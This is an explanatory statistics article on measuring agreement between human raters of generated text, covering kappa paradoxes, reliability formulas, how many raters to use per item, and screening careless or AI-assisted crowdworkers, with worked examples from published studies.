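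The chance-corrected coefficients fall between these extremes. Cohen's kappa is −0.23, linearly weighted kappa is 0.33 and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.71. ICC(2,1), which counts the difference in severity as error, is 0.77, and ICC(3,1), which does not, is 1.

Whether the gap matters depends on the study's design. If both raters score every output from two systems, the harsher rater lowers both systems' averages equally and the comparison is unaffected. If the harsher rater scores only system A and the milder one scores only system B, system A looks a point worse just because of who rated it. Correlation and ICC(3,1) would both be misleading checks in the second design.

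### High agreement with a negative kappa

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, July 2026) shows how far the coefficients can diverge on real ratings. In the study, a language model split Italian tax court judgments into separate legal issues and summarised each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law, not crowdworkers, independently checked the results for 20 judgments and rated 28 extracted issues from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. One was the "form" of the summary, which covers its coherence, readability, grammar and legal terminology.

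For form, the experts' average scores were 4.86 and 4.93. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were always within one point of each other. AC2 was 0.98, but linearly weighted kappa, quadratically weighted kappa and the ordinary correlation were all −0.11.

The paper does not print the table of score pairs, but its figures allow only one. The averages correspond to totals of 136 and 138 points out of a possible 140. Exact agreement of 78.6% means that 22 of the 28 pairs were identical, so the other six differed by one point. For the second expert's total to be two points higher, that expert must have given the higher score four times and the lower score twice. These six disagreements already account for every point that either expert deducted, so all the remaining scores must be 5s. The reconstructed table is:

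| First expert ↓ / Second expert → | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| **Total** | 2 | 26 | 28 |

By chance, both experts would give a 5 to 79.6% of the summaries (24/28 × 26/28) and a 4 to 1.0% (4/28 × 2/28). Chance agreement is therefore 80.6%, slightly more than the observed 78.6%, and kappa is (0.7857 − 0.8061) / (1 − 0.8061), or about −0.11. Weighting the disagreements would not change kappa because they are all exactly one point.

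AC2 deducts a sixteenth of a credit for each of the six one-point gaps, which leaves an average credit of 0.987. The pooled scores are six 4s and fifty 5s, which gives a chance credit of only 0.179, so AC2 is (0.987 − 0.179) / (1 − 0.179), or 0.98. Quadratic kappa uses the same observed credit but a chance credit of 0.988, and this difference in chance credit accounts for almost all of the conflict between the two coefficients.

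### Is kappa wrong, or are the ratings uninformative?

Piccioli and colleagues consider kappa misleading here. When one score dominates, the agreement expected by chance comes close to the observed agreement, so kappa can be near zero even though the raters rarely disagree. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, and statisticians now call it the *kappa paradox*. Piccioli and colleagues chose AC2 as their main coefficient because Gwet developed it to stay stable in such cases.

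Kappa is fragile in these conditions, where one summary can move it from worse than chance to clearly better. With the same totals, kappa would have been −0.11 if no summary had received a 4 from both experts, 0.26 if one had and 0.63 if two had. In a starker example from *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two people disagreed on only one of 30 yes-or-no judgments, but kappa was 0 because one of them had answered yes every time. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) also reports kappas of 0.000 where one annotator used only the more common category.

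The opposing view is that kappa is low for good reason, because the ratings contain too little information. Nearly all the scores are 5s, so they can barely show whether the experts can tell a well-written summary from a weaker one. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (Safak, 2020) derives the lowest agreement two raters can have, given how often each uses each category. If their shares of the dominant score add up to more than 1, the minimum is the excess over 1. Here that is 24/28 + 26/28 − 1 = 22/28, or 78.6%, so the experts' observed agreement of 78.6% was the lowest possible given how often each used a 5.

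AC2 cannot show that the experts noticed the same faults, because shuffling each expert's 28 scores at random among the summaries would barely change it. It would average 0.985 after shuffling, compared with its actual value of 0.984.

The negative kappa also doesn't show that the experts noticed different ones. The first expert gave four 4s and the second gave two, with none in common. If both had placed their 4s at random, this would have happened about 73% of the time. Twenty-eight ratings with so few 4s are too little evidence to tell whether the experts noticed different ones.

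Both views can therefore be right, because they concern different questions. The experts agree that the summaries are generally well written, since neither gave any of them less than a 4, but their scores provide no evidence that they agree on which summaries are better written than others. AC2 counts the shared preference for 5s as agreement, while kappa counts only agreement beyond what that preference would produce by chance.

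The experts' scores varied more on whether the model had stated each legal issue at the right level of generality. This quality had the lowest exact agreement of the nine (64.3%) and the lowest AC2 (0.93), but the second-highest quadratically weighted kappa (0.48). Although the experts disagreed more often about generality than about form, their generality ratings are better evidence that they could tell the items apart.

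Skewed scores do not always produce a low kappa, though, and a low value can be an important warning. Rehman and colleagues had two people and a judge model check whether the source text supported each of 175 statements from a chatbot's answers about a social media policy document. Nearly all of them had support. The judge model's figures below are averages of its agreement with each person, and AC1 is the version of Gwet's coefficient for unordered categories.

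| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 95.4% | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| Judge model and people | 93.1% | −0.010 | 0.926 |

The judge looks almost as good as a second person by raw agreement and AC1, but no better than chance by kappa, because it and the people seldom flagged the same statements as unsupported. Kappa is more useful for anyone who wants the judge to catch invented claims. The kappa estimate is uncertain, though, since the published figures imply that each person flagged only about 11 statements on average.

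A simple remedy is to report agreement on the uncommon scores separately. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* when they compared why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed to recommend particular brands. The two companies' models failed at the same stage in 95.1% of cases, but chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement, and kappa was 0.29. Among the 450 cases in which at least one company's models failed at a stage other than the most common one, the stages matched in only 14.9%. The equivalent figure for the legal summaries is zero out of six. This measure is deliberately harsh because it leaves out all agreement on the most common category, but readers can understand it without knowing how any coefficient estimates chance.

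If a study can still change its design, a better remedy is to include more outputs that are likely to be poor, so that the ratings can show whether raters recognise them. However, the resulting coefficient applies only to that mixture of outputs, and will usually be higher than it would be for the model's ordinary output.

### Fixed thresholds

Researchers often interpret a coefficient by looking it up in a table. Two scales are especially common, one from Landis and Koch (1977) and one from Krippendorff (1980).

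| Landis and Koch | Label | Krippendorff | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 0.67 | Discard the data |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | 0.67 to 0.80 | Draw tentative conclusions |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | 0.80 and above | Good |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | | |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | | |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | | |

A coefficient of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but grounds for discarding the data under Krippendorff's standard. Safak calls the Landis and Koch guidelines arbitrary and quotes Bakeman and colleagues' conclusion that "no one value of kappa can be regarded as universally acceptable". The values a coefficient can take depend on how the raters distribute their scores. In the legal study, the distribution of the experts' scores for form limited kappa to at most 0.63, so no pattern of agreement could have met Krippendorff's standard.

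The label also depends on the choice of coefficient. The invented raters' agreement on 200 answers is "fair" by Cohen's kappa, "moderate" by quadratically weighted kappa and "almost perfect" by AC2. The same happens with real data from *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where only 11.8% of people's answers to a yes-or-no question were yes. For the same answers, kappa was 0.411, which would be "moderate", and AC1 was 0.846, which would be "almost perfect".

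Thresholds are useful because a team that commits to a coefficient and a minimum value before collecting ratings cannot pick a flattering label afterwards. But the minimum should come from the decision the ratings will support and from what raters achieve on similar tasks. James cites a 2021 proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from repeating the rating exercise. Repeating the exercise costs more than consulting a table, but it shows how much agreement a second group of raters can realistically reach on the same task.

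### Does low agreement condemn an evaluation?

Applying Krippendorff's scale strictly would mean discarding much of the human evaluation of generated text. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, reviewed 135 papers from specialist text-generation conferences between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 reported any measure of agreement, and nine of those used a measure that did not suit their data. Averages were 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha, 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.40 for Cohen's kappa, all below the scale's minimum of 0.67.

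A year earlier, the same team had argued in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018) that low agreement is partly due to the nature of language. In their experiments, people judging automatically generated questions continued to differ for reasons that no guidelines could eliminate. People bring different background knowledge and expectations to a text, and two of them can hold different but equally valid opinions about how fluent it is. Forcing them to agree could therefore do harm by rewarding systems for text that suits the guidelines but is less like natural human language.

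In the 2019 paper, Amidei and colleagues proposed reporting correlation alongside agreement, to check whether raters who give different scores still follow a consistent pattern. Their clearest example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts had scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, too low to be acceptable on Krippendorff's scale, but a rank correlation called gamma was 0.98. The experts put the descriptions in nearly the same order but differed in severity. When they disagreed, the second usually scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

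This is a good argument against discarding those ratings. All three experts scored the same descriptions, so their differences in severity would largely cancel out in a comparison between systems. Fleiss' kappa was also a poor choice for an ordered scale because it treats near misses as full disagreements. A weighted coefficient might have been higher.

Gamma, however, exaggerates how well raters agree on order. It ignores ties, using only pairs of items to which each rater gave two different scores. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to be higher than other correlations. It can also be extremely low. For the form of the legal summaries, gamma is −1, the lowest possible value, but it is based on only eight of the 378 possible pairs of summaries. Ties are so common on a five-point scale with many 4s and 5s that reports of gamma should at least state how many pairs were used.

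The variety of language explains why honest, careful raters may disagree, but careless raters also produce low agreement, and researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from the coefficient alone. If raters' scores neither agree nor correlate, researchers need other evidence that the ratings contain information about the items.

Individual ratings may be unreliable even when the average of several is reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Krippendorff's alpha for a single person's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.571, below Krippendorff's standard. The study based its conclusions on averages across several people, which had a reliability of 0.802.

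## How many raters each item needs

An average can be more reliable than the individual ratings because the raters' errors partly cancel out. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how reliability grows as more measurements are averaged. The formula follows from the four-part model of a rating.

Suppose each item gets its own raters, drawn at random from a large population. Let *q*² be the variance of item quality, and let *e*² be the combined variance of severity, taste and momentary error. The reliability of a single rating, *r*, is *q*² / (*q*² + *e*²). If *K* raters score the item, its quality is the same in all *K* ratings, so averaging leaves *q*² unchanged. The errors differ from rater to rater, and the average of *K* independent errors has a variance of only *e*²/*K*. This gives:

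**reliability of the average = *q*² / (*q*² + *e*²/*K*) = *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)**

The right-hand form is the *Spearman-Brown formula*. The table below applies it to a single-rating reliability of 0.30. The last column shows the typical error in an item's average score if one rater's error has a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Typical error (points) |
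|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The first two extra raters add 0.26 to the reliability, but going from ten raters to 21 adds only 0.09. To find the number of raters that a target reliability *R* requires, the formula can be turned round:

**raters needed = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))**

Three raters per item is the usual number, but whether that is enough depends heavily on how much the items vary in quality. In the earlier example, single-rating reliability was 0.60 for answers that varied a lot and 0.27 for answers that were nearly all good. To reach a reliability of 0.80, the first set needs three raters per item and the second needs eleven.

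The value of *r* should be ICC(1,1) if each item has different raters, and ICC(3,1) if the same raters score every item and only the ranking matters.

### Several crowdworkers against one expert

The claim that several crowdworkers can match an expert goes back to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). The team paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $25.82 for 21,690 judgments on five language tasks, with ten judgments per item. In the task most like a rating study, workers scored 100 news headlines that six experts had already scored. They rated each headline from 0 to 100 on six emotions and from −100 to 100 on how negative or positive it was.

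Snow and colleagues measured how well each expert's scores correlated with the average of the other five. They then did the same for the average scores of one to ten workers, and looked for the smallest group that did at least as well as a typical expert.

| Judgment | One expert | Ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
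| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Negative or positive | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | More than 10 |
| Average of all seven | 0.603 | 0.694 | 4 |

The averages fit the Spearman-Brown formula well. A correlation with an outside standard should grow in proportion to the square root of reliability. One worker's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.433 on average, and the averaged scores of ten workers at 0.694, which implies a single-worker reliability of about 0.32. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.62 for four workers, compared with the actual 0.613.

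By the same calculation, agreement with the experts' scores would level off at about 0.76 even with an unlimited number of workers. Random error in the experts' own scores explains only part of this limit, since an unlimited number of experts would reach roughly 0.90. The remaining gap suggests that workers as a group read some headlines differently from experts. These are rough estimates from averages over seven quite different judgments.

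"Matching an expert" here therefore means only correlating equally well with other experts, so a group of workers could score every headline 20 points too high and still match. Also, most adults can judge whether a headline is sad, but four people without medical training might not match a doctor in judging the accuracy of a medical answer, and increasing the group to forty might not help.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

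The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Errors are not independent if raters see each other's scores, or if one person rates the same item twice from two accounts. Snow and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk guarantees judgments come from different accounts, but some people may break the rules and hold several.

The formula also assumes comparable raters. If one rater's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and another's have a standard deviation of 2, their average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4, or 1.25. The first rater alone has an error variance of 1, so adding the second makes the score worse unless the better rater gets more weight.

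Errors that all the raters share are a more serious problem. Suppose all the raters overrate confident answers and underrate cautious ones, and this shared error has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across items. Each rater also has independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.0. With *K* raters, the typical error in an item's average is then √(0.4² + 1.0²/*K*). This is 1.08 points with one rater, 0.70 with three, 0.51 with ten and 0.41 with a hundred, and it can't fall below 0.40 however many raters are added.

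The reliability of the average still climbs towards 1 as raters are added, even if they share a bias, because the four-part model counts that bias as item quality. This may have happened in *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), where Mechanical Turk workers selected to judge summaries agreed strongly with each other but less than expected with experts.

### Comparing two systems

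Many studies test only whether system A's outputs are better than system B's on average. They don't need an accurate score for each item, because errors can cancel across items as well as within them.

Suppose both systems answer the same *N* prompts, and *K* independent raters score each answer. System A may be a point better on one prompt and half a point worse on another. Let *a* be the standard deviation of these true differences. The observed difference on one prompt also contains the error in two averages, each with a variance of *e*²/*K*, so its total variance is *a*² + 2*e*²/*K*. Averaging over *N* prompts divides this by *N*:

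**standard error of the difference = √(*a*²/*N* + 2*e*²/(*NK*))**

The first term depends only on the number of prompts, so extra raters don't reduce it. The second depends only on *NK*, the total number of ratings per system. The table shows three ways to allocate 600 ratings per system if *a* is 0.8 and *e* is 1.0.

| Items per system | Raters per item | *a*²/*N* | 2*e*²/(*NK*) | Standard error |
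|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0033 | 0.066 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.081 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.0107 | 0.0033 | 0.118 |

For a given number of ratings, using one rater per item gives the most precise comparison between systems, even though it makes each item's score least reliable. Matching that precision would take about 890 ratings per system with three raters per item, and about 1,900 with ten. This difference can determine whether a study has enough statistical power to detect a small preference.

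Having the same rater score both systems' answers to a prompt further reduces the standard error, because that rater's severity cancels out of the difference between the two scores. If severity accounts for 0.3 of a total error variance of 1.0, the standard error for 600 items with one rater falls from 0.066 to 0.058 at no extra cost.

Evidence from real evaluations supports this. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 raters from Prolific judge the coherence of 500 summaries on a seven-point scale, with three raters per summary. The summaries came from four systems and a set of human-written references. Raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22. Yet when they repeatedly split the data into halves that shared no raters or documents, the average scores of the five sources correlated at 0.96 between the halves. The correlation was high partly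 because the sources differed so much, with averages from 3.52 to 5.25. Closely matched systems would be harder to rank.

Steen and Markert also found that, for a fixed budget, collecting one judgment per summary gave more reliable and statistically powerful comparisons between systems than collecting several. Only five of the 95 human evaluations of summaries in their survey of papers from 2017 to 2019 reported a single judgment per summary.

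Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion for machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, with three translators for each document. The team drew many smaller simulated studies from these data and counted how often every significant difference between systems in one study pointed the same way in another. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. For English-German, assigning all systems' versions of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues warn that these results from expert raters may apply less well to crowdworkers.

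*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives a mathematical proof for a simpler case, in which the goal is to find which of two programs sorts examples into two classes more accurately, using a limited number of labels that are sometimes wrong. It is best to collect one label each for as many examples as possible, instead of collecting several for each of fewer examples and taking a majority vote.

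A study that collects only one rating per item still needs many raters. If a single person scores all 600 answers from both systems, the result reflects that person's taste, and the 600 errors are not independent. Steen and Markert simulated evaluations of equally good systems with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. Standard significance tests that ignored which rater gave each score could produce up to eight times as many false positives as they should, and having few raters made the problem worse. To avoid this, researchers can use many raters and either average the scores within independent groups or fit a statistical model with separate terms for raters and documents.

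### Simulations that favour more raters

Two papers from researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology seem to contradict all this. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures, and that up to 100 can be worthwhile on a fixed budget. One of their main datasets has five-point ratings of the toxicity of online comments.

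Researchers fitted a simulator to the real ratings and used it to generate new ones for any number of items and raters. Simulated model A gave scores from the same distribution as people, and model B gave scores from a slightly distorted version. The researchers tested whether a study would detect that A was closer to the human scores. With mean absolute error (the average gap between a model's score and the human average), a study with 1,000 items still needed at least 25 raters per item to detect this.

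The results differ because the formula above compares the average human ratings of two systems' outputs, while these simulations test how well each model predicts human ratings. The simulations measure the absolute gap between prediction and rating, so errors in the human ratings add to the total whether they are too high or too low, and they don't cancel across items.

In an invented example, one judge model predicts every item's quality perfectly and another is always 0.3 points too high. If a rater's error has a standard deviation of 1.0, both models look poor against a single human rating, with average gaps of 0.80 and 0.83. The true difference of 0.3 shrinks to 0.04. It would be 0.11 with ten raters per item and 0.22 with a hundred. With 1,000 ratings in total, the observed difference is about 3.9 times its standard error with one rater per item and 4.4 times with ten. Studies that use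 five-point ratings to compare automatic scores often have this problem.

The number of raters each item needs depends on the measure. Homan and colleagues also counted the share of items on which A was closer than B to the human average. This measure favoured more items with fewer raters each, because small changes in an item's human average often don't change which of the two is closer.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the work to ratings in unordered categories. They note that researchers commonly collect three to five labels per item, a habit they trace to Snow and colleagues, who were studying machine learning rather than its evaluation. Their simulations used budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with one to 500 raters per item. The table shows the smallest budget that detected a moderate distortion in model B, with the number of raters per item in brackets.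 The first measure checks whether a model's most common answer matches people's. The second, *total variation*, compares the shares of human and model responses in every category.

| Ratings in the dataset | Most common answer | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, across 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
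| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For the most common answer, one or two raters per item did best in four of the five datasets. Total variation needed dozens or hundreds of raters per item. Based on these findings, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items for checking a model against the majority, more raters for capturing the range of opinion, and often more than ten raters per item. It adds that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the numbers of items and raters are balanced well.

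The larger numbers call for caution because they leave few items. Dividing each budget by its raters per item shows that the designs for total variation cover only about six to eight items in four of the datasets and a single item in the fifth. So few items can be enough in a simulator that distorts model B in the same general way on every item, but a real model may do well on recipes and badly on tax questions, and eight prompts could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say would have cost too much. Their results also depend on the statistical criterion, since at the same budgets total variation had its narrowest confidence intervals with only one to eight raters per item.

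### When extra raters are worth paying for

More raters clearly help when a study aims to measure how much people disagree about an item. Suppose 40% of people would give an answer a 1 and 60% would give it a 5. Three raters would all give the same score 28% of the time, hiding the disagreement. Ten raters would all agree less than 1% of the time. Measuring the size of the split takes many more raters, since the margin of error on the 40% is about 30 percentage points with ten raters and 10 with a hundred. A study that only needs the average disagreement across a large set of items can use two raters per item.

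Individual item scores may also matter, such as when a developer wants to find the worst answers or remove them from a dataset. In that case, the Spearman-Brown formula is the right way to choose the number of raters.

The best number of raters also depends on the cost of a new prompt. The comparison of 600, 200 and 60 items was based on prompts that cost nothing. If preparing a prompt costs as much as *c* ratings, the best number of raters for comparing two systems is about (*e*/*a*)√*c*. With the earlier values of *e* and *a*, that number is one if a prompt costs as much as one rating and five if it costs as much as 16, which is plausible when specialists have to write the prompts. If the supply of prompts is fixed at 60, going from one rater to ten cuts the standard error from 0.21 to 0.118, but no number of raters can take it below 0.103.

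Researchers can't calculate agreement or reliability if every item has only one rating. A practical compromise is to collect one rating for most items and several for a random sample.

### Mean, median and majority vote

Once an item has several ratings, a researcher has to combine them. Snow and colleagues averaged numerical ratings and took a majority vote on categories. Five-point ratings could go either way, and the choice can change the result:

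| Five ratings | Mean | Median | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 5 |

The mean uses every score but assumes equal steps between them. In the second row, a single 1 lowers the mean to 3.6, while the median, or middle score, stays at 4. The median is better if the 1 was a misclick, but worse if that rater was the only one to notice a false claim.

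A vote ignores which scores are higher or lower. In the third row, the winning score is 2, although three of the five raters gave something higher. The 2 wins with only a *plurality*, the largest share but less than half. With three raters, there is often no winner because all three scores differ, as with the 3, 4 and 5 for the rice answer.

None of the three summaries shows that raters split on the item in the last row. Its mean is 3.4, a middling score that no rater gave. Its median and vote are both 5, even though two raters gave it a 1. The median and vote are also unstable, because if one of the 5s had been a 1, both would have dropped from 5 to 1, while the mean would have dropped from 3.4 to 2.6. Adding the standard deviation makes the split visible, since it is 2.2 points for this item and 0.7 for the first.

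The mean is usually the best choice for comparing systems. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of five ratings is about as precise as the mean of three or four, so using the median wastes more than a quarter of the ratings. The median is more attractive when a few wild scores are likely and nobody can check them. A majority vote suits questions with one correct answer, such as whether a summary gives the right date. The share of raters who gave a 1 or a 2 is more useful for a safety check than the mean, median or majority vote, because an answer that two people in five consider dangerous needs another look even if its median is 5.

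## Why raters disagree: careless work, different standards, unclear items and real differences in taste

When two of five raters give an answer a 1 and the other three give it a 5, the two may have clicked without reading, or they may rate everything harshly. The prompt may have had two meanings, or the two may have disliked an answer that the others liked. A researcher should discard random clicks, adjust for harshness and rewrite unclear instructions, but a real difference in taste is a finding, and removing it makes the ratings misleading.

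In the four-part model of a rating, carelessness adds to momentary error, and a rater's harshness is the severity part. An unclear item can look like a difference in taste if each rater sticks to one reading of it, or like momentary error if a rater's reading changes from one rating to the next.

### Careless and random work

Suppose 20% of ratings are random, meaning unrelated to the item. Two raters' scores covary across items only when both ratings are genuine, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so the covariance between raters falls to 64% of what it would be if every rating were genuine. If the random ratings have the same distribution as the genuine ones, the reliability of a single rating falls in proportion, for example from 0.50 to 0.32. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 then takes nine raters per item instead of four. If the researcher could identify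 and delete the random ratings, collecting five per item would leave the necessary four on average.

Random ratings also shrink the differences between systems. If a fifth of the ratings are random, a true gap of 0.5 points becomes 0.4 points, because the random ratings show no gap on average.

Deliberate sabotage does more damage. If 20% of ratings are reversed, so that the worst items get 5s and the best get 1s, they cancel another 20% of genuine ratings, and the covariance falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of its original value.

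Carelessness is easiest to spot when only a few raters are careless. Their scores don't correlate with anyone else's, while the careful raters' scores still correlate with each other, so correlating each rater's scores with the average of the others' helps identify them. Agreement within one point is a poor way to detect carelessness, because a rater can score very highly on it by giving every item a 4.

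The best-known evidence of careless crowd work is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), in which three workers rated each of 200 short stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The team ran the task on three days, with the same human-written stories and new workers each time. All workers were in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

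| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coherence | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.05 |
| Alpha for coherence | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Average relevance | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Alpha for relevance | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

On the second day, the workers agreed no better than chance. Other workers gave an average relevance rating of 3.44 to stories by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose output soon strayed from the prompt. A team that had collected its human baseline on the third day would have concluded that GPT-2's stories were as relevant to the prompt as those written by people.

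Many workers rated the stories too quickly to have read them. The platform's timings could overstate the time spent on each story because some workers opened several tasks at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions. One worker appeared to average six minutes per story, but the median time between submissions was 13 seconds. Removing everyone with a median below 40 seconds discarded 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. It also raised the second day's average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33. Requiring an approval rate of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks barely helped, as 35% of the ratings still came from workers below the 40-second cutoff. Researchers rarely reject work, so almost everyone has a high approval rate.

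### Screening raters and weighting their scores

An *attention check* is a question that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction in the middle of the text to ignore the task and choose a particular answer. A *qualification test* is harder. Candidates rate items for which the researcher already has trusted answers, and the researcher admits only those whose ratings come close to these answers.

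In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang and colleagues screened Mechanical Turk workers with two tasks. They gave 200 workers instructions and examples, then asked them to judge three summaries on six yes-or-no questions. Sixty-two failed an attention check, and only 26 passed it and made at most one mistake. Of those 26, only 12 went on to finish an hour-long rating task. Finding them cost $514, or about $43 each. These 12 workers agreed with each other, but not so well with experts.

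Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, rating from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. Discarding the unselected workers who had rated too quickly or done fewer than three tasks made almost no difference, so speed alone does not identify good raters.

Researchers can also estimate the quality of raters from the ratings themselves. The classic method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has one true score. Each rater has a table of how likely they are to give each score for each possible true score. The method starts with a rough guess at the true scores, such as the most common rating for each item. It uses that guess to fill in each rater's table, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats both steps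 until the results barely change. Raters whose scores carry little information about the true scores end up with little influence on the result.

A later method, *MACE* (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), uses a simpler model of raters. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true score or picks a score according to their own habits, regardless of the item. A rater's competence is the probability that they give the true score. With five possible scores, MACE estimates five quantities per rater, compared with 20 in the Dawid-Skene method, so it needs less data. But it handles severity badly. If a rater always scores exactly one point too low, the Dawid-Skene method can learn to convert their 3s to 4s, while MACE treats them as incompetent.

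Zhang and colleagues tried MACE on the 276 unselected workers, keeping only those whose estimated competence was above a cut-off:

| Raters | Share of workers kept | Tasks still covered | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unselected workers | 100% | 30 of 30 | 0.080 |
| MACE, cut-off 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 0.380 |
| MACE, cut-off 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 0.472 |
| MACE, cut-off 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 0.754 |
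| Workers selected beforehand | 4% | 30 of 30 | 0.534 |

The alpha of 0.754 is the highest but the least informative, because the cut-off left an average of only 1.2 workers per task. Most of the remaining tasks therefore had only one worker and no agreement to measure. MACE also selects workers largely because they agree with others, so their agreement on the same ratings will be high. A fair test would measure agreement on new items, as the team did for the workers they had selected beforehand.

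Any method that rewards agreement can end up treating raters with unusual opinions as incompetent. If one rater in five consistently dislikes long answers, a model that assumes each item has one true score will tend to give those raters less weight, and a qualification test built on the researcher's own opinions may exclude them. The safest tests use questions with clear answers, such as whether a summary gives the right date, even when the task itself is a matter of taste. Researchers should also choose exclusion rules before they see which system wins.

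### Raters who use AI

Raters may also hand the work to a chatbot. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. Their paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries came from a language model. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on summaries that people had written for an earlier study. The estimate varied with how confident the classifier had to be to flag a summary. Keystroke records supported the result, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

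A follow-up a few weeks later, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, found that about a third of 161 Prolific workers had used a language model on a similar task. In a second experiment with 720 workers, estimated use fell from 27.6% without restrictions to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use a language model and showed the text as an image, which is harder to paste into a chatbot. Asking workers afterwards was of limited use, since only 11 of the 31 whose behaviour gave strong evidence of AI use admitted it.

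These figures are old and concern writing. Chatbot use may be lower for simple ratings, because clicking on a number is faster than consulting a chatbot. But it may be higher for long technical answers, which take several minutes to judge properly and which current models judge far better than those of 2023. A number also has no writing style that could reveal it came from a chatbot.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had noticed AI use. This doesn't show what share of workers or answers involved AI, and researchers who had met the problem were probably more likely to respond. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Of the 31 who had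 taken precautions, 21 had warned workers not to use AI, 19 had used attention checks and 10 had disabled copying and pasting.

A language model can pass an ordinary attention check because it processes every word. Velutharambath and colleagues see no reliable way to identify AI-assisted text afterwards, and they recommend reporting results both with and without the suspect answers. The same practice suits ratings, because readers need to know if system A wins only after a researcher removes the fastest workers.

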